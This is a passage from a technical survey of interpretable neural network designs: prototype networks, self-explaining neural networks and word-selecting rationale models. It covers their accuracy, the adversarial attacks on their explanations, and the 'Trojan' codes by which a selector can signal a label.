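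A class with 30 training photographs would supply 30 × 49 = 1,470 candidates.

The claim to interpretability depends on the projection step. In the earlier network, the term R₁ only pulled prototypes close to encoded images, so people had to rely on the decoder's drawing. After projection, the prototype is identical to the vector that the network computes at one position of one known photograph, and the program can show that photograph. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, call the step crucial to the proclaimed interpretability for this reason.

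Overwriting the prototypes can reduce accuracy, as Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction stays correct after this projection if the prototypes move only a little and the leading class is far enough ahead. The required lead is 2m′ log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)), where m′ is the number of prototypes per class and δ, between 0 and 1, limits how far they may move. Since the product inside the logarithm is always greater than 2, the theorem covers only predictions with a lead of more than 13.8 points when there are ten prototypes per class. It also assumes final weights of exactly 1 and 0, so it explains why projection can be harmless but doesn't guarantee this for a given network.

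### From a coarse grid to a box on the photograph

To choose which pixels to show, the program enlarges the prototype's 7 × 7 map of similarity scores to the size of the photograph. According to Xu-Darme and colleagues, it fills in the values between the cells by cubic interpolation, which draws a smooth surface through the known points. It then draws the smallest rectangle that encloses the pixels with the top 5% of values. It uses the same procedure to draw the box on the new photograph and the box on the training photograph from which the prototype came.

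In an image of 224 × 224 pixels, the top 5% is about 2,500 pixels, so a compact bright spot gives a box roughly 50 pixels wide. Because the threshold is relative to each map, a prototype that matches nothing well still gets a box, and only the score beside it shows that the match is poor.

The numbers in a ProtoPNet explanation are part of the computation, since the prediction depends on the highest score in the grid. The boxes are added afterwards and do not affect the prediction. The enlarged map is meant to show where the highest score came from. Reading it this way assumes that a cell in the top left of the grid describes the top left of the photograph, but a cell's vector may depend on pixels from the entire image.

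### Accuracy on 200 species of birds

The main test used CUB-200-2011, which Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) describe in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. It contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, most with 60 each. Wah and colleagues collected the images from Flickr and paid online workers to filter and annotate them. Each image comes with a box around the bird, the positions of 15 body parts and 312 yes-or-no attributes, such as belly colours. Even experts find many of the species hard to tell apart, especially the sparrows. Wah and colleagues' 2011 classifier correctly identified the bird in 10.3% of the uncropped photographs.

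Researchers still use the CUB dataset because it records the positions of body parts, which lets them check whether a prototype consistently falls on the same part. Of the five datasets in *OPAL* (2026), only CUB includes these positions. *Diverse by Design* (2026) also uses CUB, with ten prototypes per species.

Chen and colleagues cropped the photographs to their bounding boxes and compared ProtoPNet with the plain version of each convolutional network, trained on the same cropped images. The figures are test accuracies averaged over three runs.

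| Convolutional network | ProtoPNet | Plain network | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% | −3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% | −2.1 |

ProtoPNet did better with the two VGG networks and worse with the other four. Adding up the class totals of three ProtoPNets raised the accuracy to 84.8%, but gave readers 30 prototypes per species to look at instead of ten. Cropping the photographs also helped, since it removed most of the background. On full photographs, the three single networks tested scored between 72.7% and 75.7%.

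The absolute figures may be somewhat too high because ProtoPNet's convolutional layers were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Caltech warns on the dataset's web page that some of the dataset's images are also in ImageNet.

Later researchers did not always match ProtoPNet's 2018 results. In *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (2024), ProtoPNet-style prototypes reached only 33.6% accuracy on CUB with DenseNet-121, while prototypes compared by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors rather than the distance between them, reached 68.7%. Moffett, Willard and colleagues, including Rudin, acknowledge in *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)* that prototype networks are hard to train because they are sensitive to their settings, and they also recommend cosine similarity.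 ProtoPNet's good results therefore probably depended partly on careful tuning.

### "This looks like that" as a claim about reasoning

Chen and colleagues claim that their model, ProtoPNet, is accurate and has a "transparent reasoning process". They write that it reasons in a way "qualitatively similar" to how ornithologists and physicians explain difficult cases to other people. A radiologist, for instance, compares a suspected tumour with typical images of tumours. Chen and colleagues contrast this with attention models, which show the part of an image that mattered but no earlier case that it resembles. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) calls networks like ProtoPNet the dominant interpretable models in computer vision. Three of ProtoPNet's designers are among that paper's authors.

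The survey *This looks like what?* (2025) gives three reasons why people regard ProtoPNet as inherently interpretable: the final layer is a simple linear model, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The architecture ensures the first two, which support causal faithfulness. However, with 2,000 prototypes and 200 species, the final layer has 400,000 weights and is readable only because most of them end up near zero.

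The third concerns semantic faithfulness, which the architecture does not guarantee. Projection ties a prototype to a real patch but does not establish which property of the patch the vector records, for example the shape of a head, its colour or the leaves behind it. Chen and colleagues offered examples as evidence. The patches nearest to one prototype were all heads of black-footed albatrosses, and those nearest to another were all yellow wing stripes of golden-winged warblers. Prototypes whose nearest patches came from several species usually showed background, and the researchers could remove them automatically. They chose not to measure how well individual prototypes matched human-labelled concepts, partly because the existing benchmark did not suit fine distinctions between birds.

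## Self-explaining neural networks and their unstable concepts, 2018 to 2019

ProtoPNet gives a match with a prototype the same weight in every photograph. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola wanted a model whose weights could change between inputs while its explanations stayed as readable as those of a linear model. They saw their self-explaining neural network, or SENN, as a generalisation of the first prototype network, because distance to a stored example is only one of many features a model could use. They also wanted to show how the predictor uses its evidence, which selector-predictor models do not show.

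### From fixed weights to weights that depend on the input

The construction starts from the linear model, f(x) = θ₀ + Σᵢ θᵢxᵢ, and changes one part at a time. First, a neural network that reads the whole input computes the weights. Leaving out the constant θ₀, this gives

f(x) = θ(x)ᵀx = Σᵢ θ(x)ᵢ xᵢ

Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, relate this idea to an older family of statistical models in which the weight on one variable varies smoothly with another. In a rent model of this kind, a square metre could cost more near the centre.

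But if the weights can vary freely, they no longer explain anything. For the 50 m² flat in the rent example, a network could reach the same estimate of 870 euros with a weight of 11.40 on floor area and zero on everything else (300 + 50 × 11.40 = 870). For the same flat without a balcony, it could lower the weight on area to 9.60 and return 780. The balcony would then add 90 euros to the estimate, although both explanations give it a weight of zero. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accept that, without further constraints, such a model is no more interpretable than any other deep network. They therefore require the weights to change slowly around each input, so that the model is approximately linear locally but can still be complex overall.

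The next step replaces raw inputs with concepts, because a weight on a single pixel tells a reader very little. A second network, h, turns the input into a short list of numbers, each of which should express how strongly one concept is present:

f(x) = θ(x)ᵀh(x) = Σᵢ θ(x)ᵢ h(x)ᵢ

The concepts could be filters designed by experts, distances to prototypes, or features learned in training. A classifier computes a separate set of weights for each class. In the most general version, a function g that may be more complicated than a sum combines the contributions:

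f(x) = g(θ₁(x)h₁(x), …, θₖ(x)hₖ(x))

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call a model self-explaining if it has this form and meets five conditions:

- **P1:** g is monotone and completely additively separable, so each contribution affects the output independently of the others.
- **P2:** ∂g/∂zᵢ ≥ 0 for each contribution zᵢ = θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x), so a larger contribution never lowers the output.
- **P3:** θ is locally difference-bounded by h. This means that for every input x₀ there are numbers δ > 0 and L such that ‖x − x₀‖ < δ implies ‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖.
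- **P4:** each hᵢ(x) is an interpretable representation of x.
- **P5:** the number of concepts, k, is small.

The explanation of a prediction is the list of pairs (hᵢ(x), θᵢ(x)). A plain sum satisfies P1 and P2, and the designer satisfies P5 by choosing a small k. P4 has no formula, and what counts as interpretable depends on the application. P3 limits how much the weights can change when the concepts change, but no condition limits how much the concepts can change when the image changes.

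### Deriving the gradient penalty

P3 requires a term in the training loss. Suppose first that the weights were constant, so that the output depended on x only through the concepts z = h(x). The chain rule would then give

∇ₓf = ∇_z f · J_h(x)

where J_h(x), the Jacobian of h, is the table of how fast each concept changes with each pixel. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola want θ(x) to match ∇_z f, so that a weight states how much the output changes when its concept changes a little. This is hard to enforce directly, so they put θ(x) in the place of ∇_z f and penalise the mismatch:

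L_θ(f(x)) = ‖∇ₓf(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ_h(x)‖

The product rule shows what this term penalises in a model that uses a plain sum. The gradient of Σᵢ θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x) is θ(x)ᵀJ_h(x) + h(x)ᵀJ_θ(x), where J_θ is the Jacobian of the weights. The first part cancels, which leaves

L_θ(f(x)) = ‖h(x)ᵀJ_θ(x)‖

Suppose the input is a single number, with h(x) = 2x and θ(x) = 3 + x. At x = 1, the concept is 2, the weight is 4 and the output is 8. If x rises by 0.01, the concept rises by 0.02, and a reader who trusts the weight expects the output to rise by 4 × 0.02 = 0.08. It rises by about 0.10 because the weight changes too. The slope of the output is 10, the weight accounts for 8 of it, and the penalty is the remaining 2.

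The penalty is zero if θ is constant, however abruptly h changes with the image. It can also be zero while individual weights change, if the effects of those changes on the output cancel out.

The concepts need their own training objective. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ask that they preserve the relevant information in the input (fidelity), that a few non-overlapping concepts suffice for each input (diversity), and that people can understand them immediately (grounding). For fidelity, they train h as the encoder of an autoencoder, with x̂ as the rebuilt image. For diversity, they add a sparsity penalty, which favours concept lists with few active entries. The full loss is

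L_y(f(x), y) + λ L_θ(f(x)) + ξ L_h(x, x̂)

Here L_y is the classification loss, and λ and ξ set the strength of the other terms. Hussain, Hoenes and colleagues, who rebuilt the model in the student project *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, describe L_h as the sum of the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty.

The loss has no term for grounding. After training, the model's designers illustrate each concept with the training images that activate it most strongly, and a reader has to guess what those images have in common.

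The design also gives the image a second route to the prediction. With five concepts and ten digits, the predictor receives five concept values and 50 weights, and the network that computes the weights takes the image itself as input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola deliberately put most of the model's capacity in that network. For small colour photographs, it had five convolutional layers with up to 512 filters, while the concept encoder had two, with 10 and 20 filters. The explanation includes both the concept values and the weights, so a user can still inspect the arithmetic, but information about the class can reach the output through the weights without passing through the concepts.

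### What the designers tested

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola first checked accuracy and then tested their three aims for explanations: explicitness (people can understand an explanation immediately), faithfulness (relevance scores indicate true importance), and stability (similar inputs receive similar explanations).

On MNIST, SENN classified 99.11% of the test digits correctly without the gradient penalty (λ = 0) and 98.7% with the strongest penalty tested (λ = 1), a rise from 89 errors to about 130 on 10,000 test images. On the COMPAS data, where the task was to predict the commercial risk score from a defendant's attributes, SENN's accuracy was 82.02%, compared with 78.54% for logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. That version used the raw attributes as its concepts, so the result supports input-dependent weights but does not test learned concepts. On CIFAR-10, a set of small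 colour photographs in ten classes, SENN's accuracy was 78.56%, which its designers consider normal for a model of that size.

The evidence for explicitness consists of examples. In one MNIST model, the images that most activated Concept 3 shared a diagonal stroke and were mostly 7s, and the concept counted in favour of the prediction for both digits shown. On CIFAR-10, the concepts mostly captured dominant colours and simple patterns such as stripes. When the model misclassified a deer as a ship, the explanation suggested that the blue background had counted against "deer". This could help a developer find the cause of an error, but it also shows that these concepts were far from representing the parts of an animal.

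To test faithfulness, the researchers removed one feature at a time and correlated the resulting drops in the predicted class's probability with the features' relevance scores. Blanking out words or pixels gives a network unfamiliar inputs, but SENN avoids this problem because setting θᵢ to zero removes only the contribution θᵢhᵢ.

Because the model is a sum, the test mostly confirms its arithmetic, but it can also show how relevance scores alone can mislead. If one concept has weight 2 and value 0.1 and another has weight 0.5 and value 3, the first has the higher relevance score, but removing it lowers the output by only 0.2 points, compared with 1.5 for the second. Hussain and colleagues point out that readers should therefore look at the product of weight and value, whose sign can also differ from that of the weight. Neither the weight nor the product shows whether the concept matches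 its description, so the test measures only causal faithfulness.

The designers put most emphasis on stability. They added faint noise to a digit, which changed the predicted probability by no more than 0.0001, and the explanations from post-hoc methods changed visibly. To measure the worst case, they searched the neighbourhood B_ε(x) of each input for the point with the highest value of

L̂(x) = max over x′ in B_ε(x) of ‖θ(x′) − θ(x)‖ / ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖

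The measure resembles a local Lipschitz constant, the steepest rate at which a function changes near a point. A low value means a stable explanation. Post-hoc methods have no θ or h, so for them the measure uses their explanation scores in the numerator and the raw input in the denominator. The comparison included LIME and SHAP. SHAP uses a rule from game theory to divide a prediction among the features.

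Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola report that SENN was consistently and substantially more stable than all the alternatives. They could search for SENN's worst case with gradients, but had to test the other methods as black boxes, with 40 queries for LIME and 200 for the rest. This favoured the other methods, because a weaker search tends to miss the worst cases. Where SENN used learned concepts, however, the scores were in different units, because SENN's was divided by a change in concepts and the other methods' by a change in pixels.

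On the COMPAS data, the penalty also made the model's explanations more consistent for two people whose records differed only in whether they were listed as African American. Stronger penalties generally reduced accuracy, though a moderate penalty often improved it.

### A 9 with the concepts of a 2

Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, asked whether an attacker could change the explanation without changing the prediction. They aimed at h, the part that the stability condition leaves free. Using code from SENN's designers, they trained a model with 12 concepts on MNIST. They then took an image x of one digit, such as a 9, and a target image xₜ of another, such as a 2, and searched for a perturbed image x* that minimised

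‖h(x*) − h(xₜ)‖ + μ L_y(f(x*), y)

The first term pulls the concepts of the 9 towards those of the 2, and the second, weighted by μ, discourages any change in the predicted digit. The search used projected gradient descent, which takes many small gradient steps and, after each one, moves any pixel that has changed by more than the allowed limit back to that limit.

In Zheng and colleagues' example, the network still classified the perturbed image as a 9, but its concept values were close to those of the 2. The weights θ hardly changed. Zheng and colleagues had expected the weights to respond as they would to a 2, and they leave the discrepancy for further work. A likely reason is that the prediction depends on the weights as well as the concepts. The attack had to preserve the answer "9" while changing the concepts, and weights suited to a 9 help to do that.

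To test this across the MNIST test set, they compared three distances for each image x:

- The in-class distance runs from the concepts of x to those of the nearest other image of the same digit.
- The out-class distance runs from the concepts of x to those of the nearest image of a different digit.
- The adversarial out-class distance is the smallest distance they could reach by perturbing x and comparing it with 100 random images of other digits, while the prediction stayed the same.

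For natural images, the in-class distance was much smaller than the out-class distance, as it should be. The adversarial distance was smaller than both. An attacked image's concepts were typically closer to those of some wrong digit than a natural image's concepts were to those of the nearest image of the same digit. Zheng and colleagues show the distributions but do not report the share of images for which the attack succeeded.

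They allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.3, but the paper does not state the scale. If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, 0.3 is almost a third of the range, a large perturbation for MNIST. It can cover a digit with visible grey patches, although people can still read it. SENN's designers had standardised the pixels, and on that scale 0.3 would be only about a tenth of the range. On either scale, the perturbed image is still recognisably a 9, so an explanation that resembles that of a 2 is misleading. On the 0-to-1 scale, however, the experiment would not show that the concepts break down under changes too faint to notice.

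In the same paper, Zheng and colleagues attack the prototype network of Li and colleagues, which also fits the general form of a self-explaining model. Its concepts are the distances to 15 prototypes, and its weights are constants. The attack increased the distances to prototypes of the correct digit and reduced the distances to the others. For one handwritten 2, the distances to the two prototypes that look like a 2 rose from 0.23 and 0.34 to 1.29 and 1.12. The nearest prototype was then a 0, at 0.94, but the network still classified the image as a 2. In four of the five examples they list, the nearest prototype after the attack belonged to the wrong digit. Across the test set, attacked images were on average about as far from the prototypes of their own digit as from those of the closest other digit.

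Zheng and colleagues conclude that the network's explanation is, in effect, that a digit is a 2 because it looks like a 0. A user who looks only at the nearest prototype would conclude the same. But the network combines all 15 distances, largely by elimination, so the nearest prototype was only part of the explanation even before the attack. After the attack, the full list of distances and weights still adds up to the prediction, but it no longer shows a person which digits the image resembles, which is the purpose of showing prototypes.

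### Why the stability score missed the attack

Zheng and colleagues' attack doesn't conflict with SENN's good stability scores. The score divides the change in the weights by the change in the concepts, so a large change in the concepts lowers it. The table shows an invented model with two concepts and two possible answers. Each cell in the third and fourth columns lists the weights on the two concepts.

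| Image | Concept values | Weights for "9" | Weights for "2" | Total for "9" | Total for "2" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural 9 | 3, 1 | 2, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| Attacked 9 | 1, 3 | 2.1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 5.1 | 2.0 |
| Natural 2 | 1, 3 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 2 | 2.0 | 7.0 |

The attacked 9 has exactly the same concept values as the natural 2, but the model still answers "9" because the weights differ. Between the natural and the attacked 9, the concepts moved by √(2² + 2²) = 2.83 and the weights by 0.1. We can compare this with faint noise that moves both by 0.1, and with the same attack on a model whose weights are constant:

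| Change to the 9 | Change in θ | Change in h | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.00 |
| Attack | 0.1 | 2.83 | 0.035 |
| Attack, with constant θ | 0 | 2.83 | 0 |

The noise barely changes the explanation, but its ratio is 28 times that of the attack, which replaced the concepts of a 9 with those of a 2. Since L̂ is the highest ratio in the neighbourhood, it would be at least 1.00 for this image with or without the attack. A model with constant weights gets a perfect score of zero for every input. Zheng and colleagues note that the prototype network meets the stability condition because its weights are constant, even though their attack scrambled its distances.

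The score also depends on arbitrary units. If we multiply every concept by 10 and divide every weight by 10, all contributions and predictions stay the same, but the numerator of L̂ shrinks to a tenth and the denominator grows tenfold, so the model looks a hundred times more stable. Comparing in-class and out-class distances avoids this problem because a change of units multiplies all three distances by the same factor.

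P3 bounds changes in θ by changes in h, so, like the score, it doesn't limit how much h itself changes. Zheng and colleagues propose either adding a condition that bounds changes in h by changes in the image or training on attacked images. Later work on models with human-labelled concepts also measures changes in the concepts directly. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) counts how many concepts change state under a perturbation and separately measures how often the prediction changes.

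### What others found when they rebuilt the model

Hussain and colleagues rewrote SENN from scratch, partly because the public code seemed to contain a major bug. Zheng and colleagues had used code from SENN's designers, so if it was the same code, the bug could have affected their attack.

According to the code repository for *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, the rebuilt model reached 98.9% accuracy on MNIST and 80.9% on COMPAS, close to the original figures. Hussain and colleagues warn that both datasets are too simple to show that SENN can match the best networks without built-in explanations. They also found that accuracy fell considerably more under the gradient penalty than the original paper reports, so stabilizing the weights may reduce accuracy more than the MNIST figures suggest.

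They were most disappointed by the explanations. They struggled to find any example whose explanation made sense, and the sensible ones were not typical of what the model produced. One reason is how SENN presents its concepts. Showing the images that activate a concept most strongly is an arbitrary choice, and showing those that activate it least could suggest a different meaning. Sparsity doesn't prevent overlap either, because a single concept can mix stroke thickness with roundness.

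*Concept Activation Regions* (2022) offers a more systematic check. It compares the five concepts of a SENN on MNIST with four features that people can name: loops, vertical lines, horizontal lines and curvature. One concept had a correlation of 0.71 with vertical lines, another had the same correlation with horizontal lines, and a third tracked loops. The other two matched none of the four features well. A correlation of 0.71 means that the feature accounts for only about half of the concept's variation, so even "vertical line" would be an incomplete label. The vertical-line concept also had a correlation of −0.69 with curvature, so "not curved" would describe it almost as well.

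### Attempts to steady the concepts

Hussain and colleagues tried to improve the concepts with a β-variational autoencoder, which maps each image to a small cloud of points in latent space rather than to a single point. Training pushes these clouds towards a standard bell-shaped distribution with independent coordinates, and the parameter β controls how strongly. Nearby points should then decode to similar images, so the program can display a concept by varying its value and redrawing the digit each time. In one model, varying one concept changed the digit's width and varying another changed its slant. This shows a reader more about a concept than a few extreme examples do, but some concepts still overlapped, and the researchers did not test the model against attacks.

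Günther, Höhn and Schnuck, in *Exploring Siamese Networks for Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, worked on the robustness of h itself. Their model, VSiamSENN, takes three images at each training step: the one to classify, another of the same class and one of a different class. Training pulls the concepts of the first two together and pushes those of the third away. It also penalises large changes in the concepts after small changes in the image, as Zheng and colleagues had proposed.

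They then measured the three distances again, with a pixel limit of 0.2 instead of 0.3. In the original SENN, the adversarial out-class distance was about as small as the in-class distance, so the attack often succeeded. In VSiamSENN, it stayed clearly larger than the in-class distance, and the attack rarely worked. The two models had similar accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10. This suggests that the design does not force h to be unstable. But the training uses class labels to group the concepts, and a concept list that recorded little more than the digit's class would also be stable and do well on this test, even though its explanations would do little more than restate the prediction.

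Adversarial training, the other repair that Zheng and colleagues suggested, has been tested mainly on concept bottleneck models, whose concepts have human labels. In *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) describe attacks that delete concepts from an explanation, add false ones, or do both, without changing the predicted class. In a knee X-ray, for instance, an attacker could raise the value for bone spurs without changing the predicted severity of the disease, and a doctor might treat a problem that does not exist. The researchers trained models to withstand such attacks and report that the defence was effective. They also found that concepts were easier to attack when the model learned them together with the prediction than when it learned them first and kept them fixed. SENN also learns its concepts together with the prediction,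 but without concept labels, so the result may not carry over exactly.

Many later designs kept SENN's weighted sum but dropped the gradient constraint meant to keep its explanations stable, a departure Ji and colleagues note. *Q-SENN* (Norrenbrock, 2024) describes a model that labels the relation between each class and each feature as positive, negative or neutral, and uses about five features per class on average, which makes the weights much easier to read. Because these relations are fixed for each class, Q-SENN would also get a perfect score of zero on the 2018 stability measure, however much its features change when the image changes.

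Heavy computation is another reason to change the design, since the original penalty needs the Jacobian of the concepts with respect to every pixel. Sawada and Namamura (2022), in *C-SENN*, could not run the original SENN on photographs from a driving dataset. An earlier modified version dropped the decoder and computed the penalty from an object detector's features instead of the pixels. C-SENN adds two training losses. One trains the model to assign similar concepts to images that call for the same driving action. The other keeps concepts from duplicating one another and makes each concept respond similarly when noise hides everything outside the detected objects.

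C-SENN predicted four driving actions with an average F1 score of 0.618, about the same as a concept bottleneck model trained on human labels (0.610). The modified SENN scored 0.539, and a network without a concept layer scored 0.367. C-SENN's learned concepts had little correlation with the dataset's 21 human labels, which include "green light" and "good visibility". In heat maps, one concept responded to the right-hand side of every object and another to the foot of every object. Sawada and Namamura regard such concepts as possible new insights, since human annotators had not thought of them. They did not measure how the concepts respond to adversarial perturbations.

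## How the choice of words can give away the answer, 2019 to 2021

The words that a selector passes to the predictor need no labels, unlike the concepts of a self-explaining network. But the predictor can use the selector's choice of words as well as their meaning, and training the two together can turn that choice into a signal for the answer.

### A code made of trivial words

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) calls this failure degeneration. In its toy example, every text belongs to one of two classes, and the selector passes on only the first word for class 0 and only the last word for class 1. The mask replaces unselected words with zeros instead of deleting them, so the predictor can tell the class from the selected word's position alone. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes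 a selector that signals the class with punctuation, passing on a comma for one class and a full stop for the other.

Such a code nearly minimizes the 2016 training loss, because the prediction error is zero, the selection is one word long, and the mask switches at most twice. The architecture's guarantee also holds. But a reader who sees a highlighted comma learns nothing about why the model made its prediction.

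A code requires a selector that can work out the class from the whole text, and nothing in the architecture prevents this.

Yu, Chang and colleagues looked for a code in a trained copy of the 2016 model. They used comments on the appearance of beers, labelled positive or negative, and penalised selections of more than three pieces or more than 20% of the words. The model tended to select colours. In a positive comment that mentioned a "huge tan head" and "thick lacing" (the foam that clings to the glass), it selected "dark-brown/black color". The researchers suspect that the model had learned to use some colour words to signal "positive" and others to signal "negative". It was right on 76.4% of the development examples, compared with 82.3% for a network that read the whole comment. This evidence is only suggestive, because drinkers may prefer the look of dark beers, which would make colour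 a weak but genuine clue.

*Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) reports that its own selector-predictor network, which picked sentences, degenerated in most cases. The selector usually encoded the answer in the position of the sentences it picked, and this tended to involve the first sentence. The researchers therefore divided each document into ten parts, compared where the selections fell for each class, and rejected any version of the model in which the classes differed by more than 20% in at least one part.

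Finer labels seem to make codes less likely. When Yu, Chang and colleagues trained the 2016 model on beer ratings, 90.1% of the words it selected came from the right sentences, compared with 86.1% when they reduced the ratings to positive and negative. They attribute the difference to the more detailed feedback that ratings provide. A code would also need many distinct signals to convey ratings, but only two to convey positive or negative.

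### A third network that reads the unselected words

If the selector passes on only a comma, all the informative words remain among the unselected ones. Yu, Chang and colleagues use this to detect a code. Let X be the text, Y its label, R the selected words and Rᶜ the rest. The conditional entropy H(Y|R) measures how uncertain the label remains for someone who has read only R. A good selection must then meet three conditions:

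- **Sufficiency:** p(Y|R) = p(Y|X), so the selected words predict the label as well as the whole text does.
- **Comprehensiveness:** H(Y|Rᶜ) ≥ H(Y|R) + h, so the unselected words leave the label more uncertain than the selected words do, by at least a margin h.
- **Compactness:** the selection contains at most s words, and the mask switches at most c times.

A comma code meets the conditions of sufficiency and compactness but fails comprehensiveness. To enforce this condition, the researchers add a third network, the complement predictor, which tries to predict the label from the unselected words. The selector now trains to minimise

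L_p + λ_g L_g + λ_s L_s + λ_k L_k, with L_g = max(L_p − L_rest + h, 0)

Here L_p is the predictor's cross-entropy loss, L_rest is the complement predictor's, and L_s and L_k penalise selections that exceed the limits on words and switches. The predictor and the complement predictor each train to lower their own loss. The selector trains to lower the predictor's loss and raise the complement predictor's, but only until the gap between the two losses reaches h.

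The following invented numbers show the effect when h = 0.5 and λ_g = 1. The loss for an example is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label.

| Selection | Probability from selected words | L_p | Probability from the rest | L_rest | L_g | L_p + L_g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative words | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.11 |
| A comma as code | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

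Without the third network, the code has the lower loss, at 0.05 against 0.11. With it, the informative words win clearly.

Yu, Chang and colleagues prove that a selection rule meeting all three conditions minimises this loss if the two predictors are flexible enough. The theorem does not guarantee that such a rule exists for a given length limit or that training will find it. They train the selector with the same REINFORCE-style estimate as the 2016 model, but its reward uses the two predictors' accuracies instead of their losses, which keeps it bounded.

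They also give the selector a label along with the text, which a classifier predicts from the full text. This "introspective" selector can choose words that support the predicted label, which should improve accuracy. It also makes a code much easier to learn, because the selector no longer has to work out the label while it chooses words.

### What the third network improved

The researchers tested four combinations on beer reviews. The two accuracy columns below are based only on comments about appearance, with about eight words selected from each. The precision column is based on full reviews, with 10% of the words selected. It shows the share of those words that are in sentences about appearance.

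| Model | Accuracy from selected words | Accuracy from unselected words | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 87.1% | 51.3% | – |
| Random selection | 74.3% | 83.1% | 17.8% |
| 2016 model | 81.4% | 74.6% | 86.1% |
| 2016 model with third network | 82.9% | 73.2% | 86.5% |
| Introspective selector | 87.0% | 85.8% | 68.4% |
| Introspective selector with third network | 85.3% | 73.6% | 85.7% |

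Without the third network, the introspective selector degenerates. It is almost as accurate as a network that reads the full text, but the words it leaves out predict the label nearly as well as the words it selects, and almost a third of its selections come from the wrong sentences. Adding the third network lowers accuracy by 1.7 points and raises precision by 17 points.

The benefit for the 2016 model was much smaller. With 20% of the words selected, the share of human-marked words it found rose from 80.0% to 85.2%. On the appearance comments, however, the accuracy of predictions from the unselected words barely changed. Even with the third network, it was above 73%, when guessing would give about 50%. Either the eight-word limit was too tight to include all the evidence or the selector had not learned to find it. On a harder task, which was to identify the relation between two things named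 in a sentence, with 19 possible answers, the third network reduced the accuracy of predictions using the introspective model's unselected words from 56.6% to 29.1%.

Two people also tried to guess the label of beer comments with the selected words blanked out. For the introspective model with the third network, they judged the remaining text insufficient in 54.0% of cases, and their guesses were right 58.0% of the time. For the 2016 model, the figures were 43.5% and 63.5%.

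Later researchers have used comprehensiveness as a general measure of explanations. In *This Reads Like That* (2023), Fanconi, Vandenhirtz and colleagues removed the selected words from film reviews and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. It fell by 19 points for a model of the 2016 type and by 53 points for their own network, which compares sentences with prototypes. A small fall does not prove that a model uses a code, because a review that praises the acting, the script and the music remains positive without one of those compliments.

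### Trojan explanations

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, the 2020 paper in which Jacovi and Goldberg examine what people expect of highlighted words, gives a broader name to such codes. A Trojan explanation contains information about the answer in a form that a reader would not expect and could not easily decipher. Jacovi and Goldberg list three kinds:

- The mask itself gives the answer, for example through the position or number of the selected words.
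- An arbitrary mapping links tokens to classes, as in the code of commas and full stops.
- The answer follows by default. If the selection contains no evidence for any other class, the predictor chooses the one class that remains.

To test whether such signals occur in practice, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate recurrent network to guess each trained model's decision from the zeros and ones of its masks, without the text. A dash means they could not get training to converge.

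| Dataset | Chance | 2016 model | Bastings and colleagues' model | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 50.0% | 59.7% | 62.8% | 52.2% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 50.0% | 69.1% | – | 54.2% |
| Elec (product reviews) | 50.0% | 60.8% | – | 58.4% |
| AGNews (news topics) | 25.0% | 41.4% | 42.4% | 35.4% |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 33.3% | 33.5% | – | 38.9% |
| 20News (discussion topics) | 5.0% | – | 9.5% | 11.1% |

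On IMDB, a network given the masks but no words recovered the 2016 model's decision in 69.1% of cases. Jacovi and Goldberg caution that this shows the masks contain information about the decision, but not that the predictor uses it. Even a mask that only marks relevant words could reveal the decision, because reviewers may put praise and complaints in different places or use more words to complain. A mask also shows how long the review is. The chance figures assume that a model predicts every class equally often, but if it calls 60% of reviews positive, always guessing "positive" will be right 60% of the time.

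The FRESH results help to judge how much a mask might reveal about the answer without a learned code. FRESH chooses its words before the second classifier is trained, so the selector cannot learn to send it a code. The answer could still be predicted from the masks better than chance on every dataset. On IMDB, the masks revealed much less than those of the 2016 model. This is consistent with joint training adding a signal, but the methods also differ in how they choose words and how many they keep.

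In a second experiment, Jacovi and Goldberg tried to predict a model's decision using only the number of selected words, the number of capital letters and the counts of a few characters, such as commas, dashes and brackets. On IMDB, these counts predicted the 2016 model's decision 57.8% of the time when taken from the selected text and 51.2% when taken from the full text. The selected text gave better predictions in every case they could test, but usually by only a few percentage points.

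### When the real decision comes before the selection

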